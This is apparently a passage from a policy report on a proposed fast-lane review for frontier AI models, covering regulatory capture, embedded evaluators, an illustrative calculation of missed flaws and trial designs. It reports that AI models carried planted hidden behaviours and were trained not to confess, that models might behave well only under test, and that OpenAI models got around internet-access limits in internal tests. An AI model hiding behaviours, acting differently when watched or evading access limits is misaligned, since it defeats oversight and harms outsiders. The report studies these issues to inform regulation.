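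Most later work develops the argument but doesn't measure the effect. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use their own safety techniques and evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely in AI because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they don't understand it turn to those companies for advice.

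### Rules that only invited companies have seen

The White House's unpublished August framework gives some companies an advantage unrelated to safety. Companies that officials didn't brief may not volunteer for review because they don't know enough about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

Suppose two developers finish similar models at the same time. The first has heard how officials decide whether a model is covered, and has already built the secure environment and access logs they expect. The second learns about these requirements only when it asks for a review, and needs six weeks to meet them. The first gets to market sooner even if the government spends 30 days reviewing each model. A fast lane would widen the gap if the first developer knew what to file before training and the second didn't.

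Twenty-eight organisations asked the president to publish the framework in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories range from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation. They accept that the government may have to withhold some parts for security reasons.

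The harm to makers of open models is less clear than the letter suggests, because the framework reportedly exempts them (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Small companies with closed models are more exposed, and may also need to know the rules long before they build something the rules cover.

Large companies would still have an advantage if the rules were published. Khan calls OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier, and notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold would be or who would pay.

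### Officials with power over companies

Government can also gain too much control over the companies. In the summer of 2026, officials removed Anthropic's models from the market and delayed OpenAI's without a published standard. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asks how the government decides that a model is risky enough to restrict, and requests an unclassified answer within 30 days.

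A company that can't predict the regulator's decision has good reason to please officials. It might drop a lawsuit, cut its prices for federal agencies or stop criticising a policy, none of which would make its model safer. Early disclosure could add to the pressure, because officials would know about a product months before launch and hold the company's secret plans. There is no public evidence that officials have used a training plan to put pressure on a company, but the FDA's voucher disputes show that a programme for faster review can be used for other political aims.

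Political discretion can also help companies. *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target* (2026) reports that the administration's political priorities at the FDA have given drug companies new ways to lobby, which they are trying to use. Officials who can grant favours attract people who want them, so industry capture may increase along with political control.

AI companies wouldn't be the only ones trying to influence the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and other established groups. They might press a central regulator to hold back a model that competes with them. A rule that limited the review to specified dangers and allowed appeals would make it harder for any of these groups to use the review for their own ends.

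### Separating advice from decisions

The simplest way to keep a regulator from becoming a developer's partner is to have different officials advise the developer and judge its model. In 2019, the European Ombudsman similarly recommended that the European Medicines Agency ensure, as far as possible, that experts who advise a company on a drug before it applies for approval do not also write the drug's assessment.

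The second group would, however, lose some of the knowledge that early disclosure was meant to provide. It could read the filing and a written record of the advice, but would not have attended the meetings. A small agency without enough specialists for two groups could ask a few outsiders, perhaps from Britain's AI Security Institute, to check the final judgement.

Cooling-off periods weaken a regulator's temptation to please a future employer. American law generally makes a senior examiner assigned to a bank wait a year after leaving government before working for that bank. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have the same benefit, but it might also put off people who could earn far more in industry and would worry about falling behind the field. Recusal would be less burdensome. For example, an evaluator who had come from OpenAI could work only on other companies' models for the first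 year or two.

Published decisions help guard against all four routes, because outsiders can then compare what a regulator knew with what it did. The public learned from the FDA's own documents that managers had overruled the agency's reviewers on Aduhelm. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its test methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their content. Developers could still comment on a draft, as long as everyone else could too. Khan also suggests that companies file confidential, unredacted versions of their safety reports, so a regulator can check what they left out of the public ones.

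### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

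These arrangements could place observers inside the company who don't work for it, which the FAA lacked. An embedded evaluator might notice that a model had changed since the developer filed its plan, or that staff were already using it in a way the plan didn't mention. The right to publish matters because it prevents the company from hiding a bad result.

The evaluators are still there by invitation, so a company could narrow the scope next time or decline to renew the agreement. An organisation that wanted to keep its access might soften its criticism. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and those examiners have had this problem even though they have legal authority. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. He found that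 they had been too deferential to the banks.

A law could give embedded evaluators a right of access that a company couldn't withdraw, and require them to rotate between developers every year or two. Audits pose a similar problem because, under OpenAI's proposal, each developer would hire and pay its own auditor. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are so few frontier developers. Officials would need the inside access that METR has, and their reports would need protection from a company's veto and from the officials' own superiors.

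## When the bargain helps and when it harms

The bargain trades testing time for early information and, perhaps, staff who can work on other models. A small calculation, using only invented figures, shows how much of either would make up for the lost testing.

### Counting the flaws that a review misses

If each flawed model has one dangerous flaw, the average number of flaws that get past a review is

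missed flaws = models × share flawed × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models. Fifty come from developers that volunteer their training plans, and 5 percent of those models have a dangerous flaw. The other 50 come from developers that do not, and 15 percent of those models have one. The ordinary 60-day review finds 70 percent of flaws. On average, it misses 50 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.75 flaws in the volunteers' models and 50 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 2.25 in the others, or 3.0 in total.

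The regulator then moves the volunteers to a 30-day review that, without other changes, finds only 50 percent of flaws.

| Case | Missed among volunteers | Missed among others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review for everyone | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Fast lane finds 50 percent | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| Fast lane finds 50 percent, and freed staff raise detection among the others to 80 percent | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
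| Early disclosure restores detection in the fast lane to 70 percent | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Early disclosure and freed staff both help | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

If nothing else changes, the fast lane misses half a flaw more, on average, in each of the volunteers' models than an ordinary review would, an increase of two-thirds. Those models still reach the public with fewer flaws than the others, 1.25 against 2.25, because they had fewer to begin with. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for this selection effect would conclude that the fast lane was safe.

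Freed staff can reverse the loss. If they raise detection among the other models to 80 percent, the total falls to 2.75, and the regulator breaks even at about 76.7 percent. A small improvement is enough because the other group has three times as many flaws to find. If 10 percent of the models in each group were flawed, detection among the others would have to reach 90 percent. If the volunteers were the riskier group, with the original shares of flawed models reversed, even a perfect review of everyone else could not make up the loss.

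Whether the freed time would be enough depends on how quickly reviewers find flaws. Suppose they find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each day. A review that misses 30 percent of flaws after 60 days would miss about 55 percent after 30 days and 16 percent after 90. If the regulator used all the days it saved on volunteers to review the other models, the total would fall to about 2.6. But if the early work with volunteers took more than about 14 of the 30 days saved on each model, the total would rise above 3.0 and the fast lane would do harm.

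In the fourth case, early disclosure makes the shorter review as good as the longer one. That would take a gain of 20 percentage points. Better preparation could produce a gain of that size, judging by an experiment in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 models and set an AI agent to find them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best of the extra tools, which used another model to generate varied prompts.

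The experiment tested tools, though, not advance knowledge of a developer's plans. One of the other tools reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent, so more preparation does not always help. The tools also helped the agent find different flaws. When the agent could read a set of automated test conversations, it caught models that deferred too much to users more often (41 of 64 attempts, against 17), but caught a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare less often (37 of 64, against 60). A regulator that dropped one test to save time might therefore lose most of its ability to find a particular kind of flaw, even if its average detection rate barely changed.

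### Flaws that last longer or reach more people

A missed flaw does more damage the longer it stays in use. If 3.0 missed flaws each last 30 days before someone corrects them, the public faces 90 flaw-days. If the fast lane cuts the number to 2.75 but each flaw lasts 40 days, the public faces 110 flaw-days, a worse result despite fewer missed flaws. Corrections could slow down if, for example, the regulator moved people from monitoring released models to reading training plans. With 2.75 missed flaws, the fast lane is better only if corrections take less than about 33 days on average.

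The trade also depends on how many people each flaw reaches. In the case with a total of 2.75, the fast lane lets through 0.5 more flaws among the volunteers and catches 0.75 more among the others. That is worthwhile only if a volunteer's flaw does, on average, less than 1.5 times as much harm as anyone else's. The most likely volunteers are large companies with huge numbers of users. If their flaws did ten times as much harm, the extra half a flaw would do more harm than a perfect review of the other models could prevent. But a flaw in an open model could do more harm per user, because nobody can recall the weights, so a large company's flaw will not always be the more harmful one.

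The calculation leaves out two benefits of the bargain. Customers get useful models sooner, and the regulator can learn from an early filing about a model that the company will use internally and never release.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Drug studies can suggest which way the figures in this calculation would move, but a regulator can't use them to work out whether a 30-day review of an AI model would find 50 percent of flaws or 65.

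Carpenter and Ezell explain why approval regulation fits frontier AI badly, starting with the difficulty of defining the product. Developers and customers keep altering AI models, and it is unclear which changes should count as a new product. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a definition covering too many models would spread reviewers so thinly that they missed more risks, while a narrow one would let dangerous models escape review. If each model came in four versions and every version needed its own review, the same staff would have 15 days for each instead of 60. At the steady rate of finding flaws assumed earlier, they would miss 74 percent of flaws instead of 30 percent.

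Regulators also know much less about how AI can go wrong. A drug reviewer knows to look for liver damage, and doctors know what liver damage does to a patient. The reviewer mainly has to estimate how often a new drug causes it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a formula from insurance to show what is missing for AI. Total harm over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

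where N is the number of harmful events and each Z is the loss from one of them. Insurers can estimate both from past events if they know what kinds of event to count. For frontier AI, nobody can yet write a complete list.

This makes any detection rate for AI misleading, because reviewers can measure it only for flaws that someone has thought to look for. If one flaw in five is of a kind nobody has imagined, a review that finds 70 percent of the rest finds only 56 percent of all flaws. Carpenter and Ezell cite the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. More time would not have helped the testers if they had spent it running the same scenarios. Six months' notice may therefore be more useful against unimagined dangers than an extra 30 days of standard tests, provided that someone uses the notice to think of new tests.

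A US Treasury exercise offers a model for doing this methodically. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose the same exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. They argue that having to price each scenario would discourage both wild speculation and complacency. They concede that AI disasters might be harder to price, because one could set off others. The estimates could still help a regulator decide which tests a fast lane must never drop.

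A drug also cannot behave differently because it is in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might encourage an advanced model to behave well in tests but not in use. If so, the regulator's tests could become less informative as models improved, however long the review lasted.

Most drug side effects harm the person who takes the drug, who can weigh the risk with a doctor, though there are exceptions, such as opioid painkillers, which fed an epidemic of addiction. With AI, harm to outsiders is a central worry. One example is the Hugging Face hack, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces to OpenAI models that got around limits on their internet access during internal tests. Patients who campaign for faster drug approval accept a risk to themselves in return for a possible cure, but an AI company's customers may want an early release whose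 risks fall partly on other people. Their impatience is therefore a weaker argument for speed.

AI risks can also spread between countries. A model that passes a lax review abroad could lead to an attack on American computers, whereas a drug approved abroad mostly affects patients there. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international minimum rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicine. Tighter review in one country protects its public less if dangerous models remain available elsewhere.

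Finally, AI developers release new versions within months of each other, so a developer could replace its model many times in the years that a drug's safety problems typically take to appear. Each new version might remove a flaw early or inherit it. A regulator measuring the time to correction should therefore count a flaw as corrected only when it is gone from every version in use.

The evidence about incentives, such as a company's reason to delay a study that could end its sales, probably applies to AI better than the evidence about harm does. But we don't yet know how large these effects are in AI.

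### The case for adapting approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. They point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but gave it no veto over new ones. The veto and the effectiveness requirement came decades later, as scientists developed better methods of testing. Rules for AI could grow the same way, with regulators learning from lighter requirements what to ask for next.

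*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval. The bargain could serve as an early stage. Carpenter suggests that regulators use a registration system to learn what each extra piece of required information costs and what it adds. For instance, if a regulator found that developers' lists of planned tests helped reviewers find flaws but their forecasts of a model's abilities did not, it could stop requiring the forecasts.

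Learning from experience need not lead to weaker rules either. European countries once asked for less evidence about drugs than the United States did, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider European regulation stricter. Countries therefore do not always compete by lowering their standards, though drug companies had much longer to adjust than AI companies are likely to get.

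A gradual approach is risky because a regulator could learn its most important lesson from a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may call for strict rules from the start. An AI disaster could be far larger than the poisonings that led Congress to give the FDA its veto. A regulator could reasonably try a shorter review for everyday flaws, such as insecure code, while keeping the full tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

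### What each term of the bargain would change

The details of the bargain would determine which figures in the calculation move.

| Term | Figure it changes |
|---|---|
| Extra staff pay for the speed | Detection in the fast lane |
| Volunteers go first in the queue, with no cut in tests | Waiting time, with detection unchanged |
| No automatic release at the deadline | Detection when the regulator is overloaded |
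| The regulator verifies filings and punishes false ones | Share flawed among volunteers, and detection |
| A material change ends the right to faster review | Detection in the fast lane |
| Permission lapses without follow-up | Days until correction |

Extra staff are the most direct remedy, but some steps, such as thinking about the results, cannot be hurried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, notes that some past releases left only hours or days for considering results. It asks companies to report how long the responsible teams had to do this. A review deadline should leave several days between the last test and the decision.

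Moving volunteers to the front of the queue would make other developers wait longer. If every model waits 40 days for its review to begin and half of them move to the front, the other half will wait about 80 days, since the reviewers have the same amount of work. That delay gives developers a strong reason to file early, but it also hurts newcomers who did not know they were building a frontier model. They might need an exemption the first time.

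Automatic release, which OpenAI has proposed for reviews that miss their deadline, could erase the benefit of a fast lane. Suppose freed staff have raised detection among the other 50 models to 80 percent, but ten of those models reach the deadline half tested, with detection at 40 percent. The regulator then misses 0.9 flaws among those ten instead of 0.3. This raises the total number of missed flaws from 2.75 to 3.35, which is worse than having no fast lane.

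False filings could do similar damage. If the developers of just five of the riskier models got into the fast lane by filing misleading plans, the total would rise from 2.75 to almost 3.0, erasing nearly all the benefit. The regulator should therefore check some of the facts in each filing, such as the computing power a developer has reserved, before granting faster review. A fine for lying may not deter a rich company. The AI Now Institute argues that technology firms treat fines as an ordinary business expense, whereas drug companies obey the FDA because it controls their access to the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. The same is probably true of AI developers, so losing faster review for their next two models might deter them more than a fine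 would.

A material change is one that makes the filing a poor guide to the finished model, such as a much longer training run or a new method that lets the model act unsupervised. The testers would then have prepared for the wrong model, and the advantage of early disclosure could disappear. A developer that reported the change promptly should return to the ordinary 60-day review. A developer that hid it should also lose faster review for its next model, so that the penalty for hiding a change is greater than the penalty for reporting one.

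Embedded evaluators could help detect hidden changes. In March 2026, an evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment inside developers, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. They would accept periodic reviews of flexible length only as a temporary substitute.

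Letting permission expire would limit the harm from the flaws that last longest. Suppose nine flaws in ten take 20 days to correct and the tenth takes 220, which gives the 40-day average in the bad case above. If permission expired after 120 days unless the developer had finished its follow-up study and corrected what it found, the average would fall to 30 days. The 2.75 missed flaws would then produce 82.5 flaw-days instead of 110. Ordinary review produces 90, so the fast lane would do less harm. This works only for models the developer can switch off.

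Experience with drug approvals supports making the expiry automatic. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments (31 percent).

### How to test the fast lane

A regulator could find out whether faster review does harm by assigning it at random. Developers who volunteered for the trial would file their plans before training, and the regulator would reject incomplete filings. Half of the eligible models would then get a 30-day review and the other half a 60-day review. Random assignment would make careful companies as likely to land in one group as in the other, which would remove the selection effect.

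Developers would still have a reason to take part, because their average wait would be 45 days, compared with 60 for a developer that filed nothing. The regulator should draw the lots after accepting the filing, so that a developer could not write a more careful plan because it knew it had drawn the shorter review.

That comparison would measure the effect of speed but not of early disclosure, because both groups had disclosed. A second draw could test early disclosure by splitting each group in half. Testers would read the plans for one half months ahead, while the plans for the other half would stay sealed until the models arrived. If early disclosure made up for lost time, the 30-day reviews with open plans would find about as many flaws as the 60-day reviews with sealed plans. An official outside the trial would have to read every sealed plan right away, in case it described something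 the government needed to stop.

After release, the regulator would monitor all models equally closely, and the people judging whether a problem was serious would not know which review the model had received. The trial should also have a rule for stopping early, for example if two fast-lane models caused serious harm that a longer test would probably have prevented.

The obstacle is the small number of frontier models. To distinguish between detection rates of 50 and 70 percent, the trial would need about 93 flawed models in each group, according to a standard calculation that allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real difference. If 5 percent of volunteers' models are flawed, that means reviewing about 3,700 models, which would take a regulator about 186 years at 20 a year.

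Researchers could make the trial feasible by planting known flaws in copies of older models. They could mix these with unaltered copies and give review teams more or less time to find the flaws, with or without a training plan. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of their 56 models, or 896 times, for every set of tools. Human teams could not work at that rate, but they could review enough models to check whether the agent's results held for people too.

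The result would depend on how the researchers planted the flaws. The best tool in *AuditBench* found more than 80 percent of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. For models that had learned from example conversations, the gain from the tool was modest, and it largely vanished when *AuditBench* also used its stronger method of training models not to confess. A good trial would use several methods of planting flaws. It would also need more capable models, because the main experiment in *AuditBench* used Llama 3.3 70B, which is far behind the current frontier.

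The regulator could learn more from each real model by continuing to test it after a fast-lane release. It would announce its decision on day 30, keep testing until day 60 and record every flaw it found only in the extra month. This would compare the shorter and longer reviews on the same model. If the regulator found nothing serious in the extra month for any of the first 20 models, that would be modestly reassuring, although the true share of models with serious flaws that the shorter review misses could still be as high as about 14 percent. If it found serious flaws in three of the 20, it would have good reason to lengthen the review.

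None of these designs would show whether freed staff find more flaws in other developers' models, because reviewers who continue the tests aren't freed for other work. To measure that, the regulator could drop the extra month of testing, open the fast lane in randomly chosen quarters and close it in the others, and record where its reviewers spent their time. With only four quarters a year, a clear answer would take a long time.

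A trial with real release dates would need a law requiring developers to wait for a review, and the administration has shown no interest in one. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But CAISI could run the trial with planted flaws without any power over releases. It would need altered models, secure computers and enough testers to compare a hurried review with an unhurried one.
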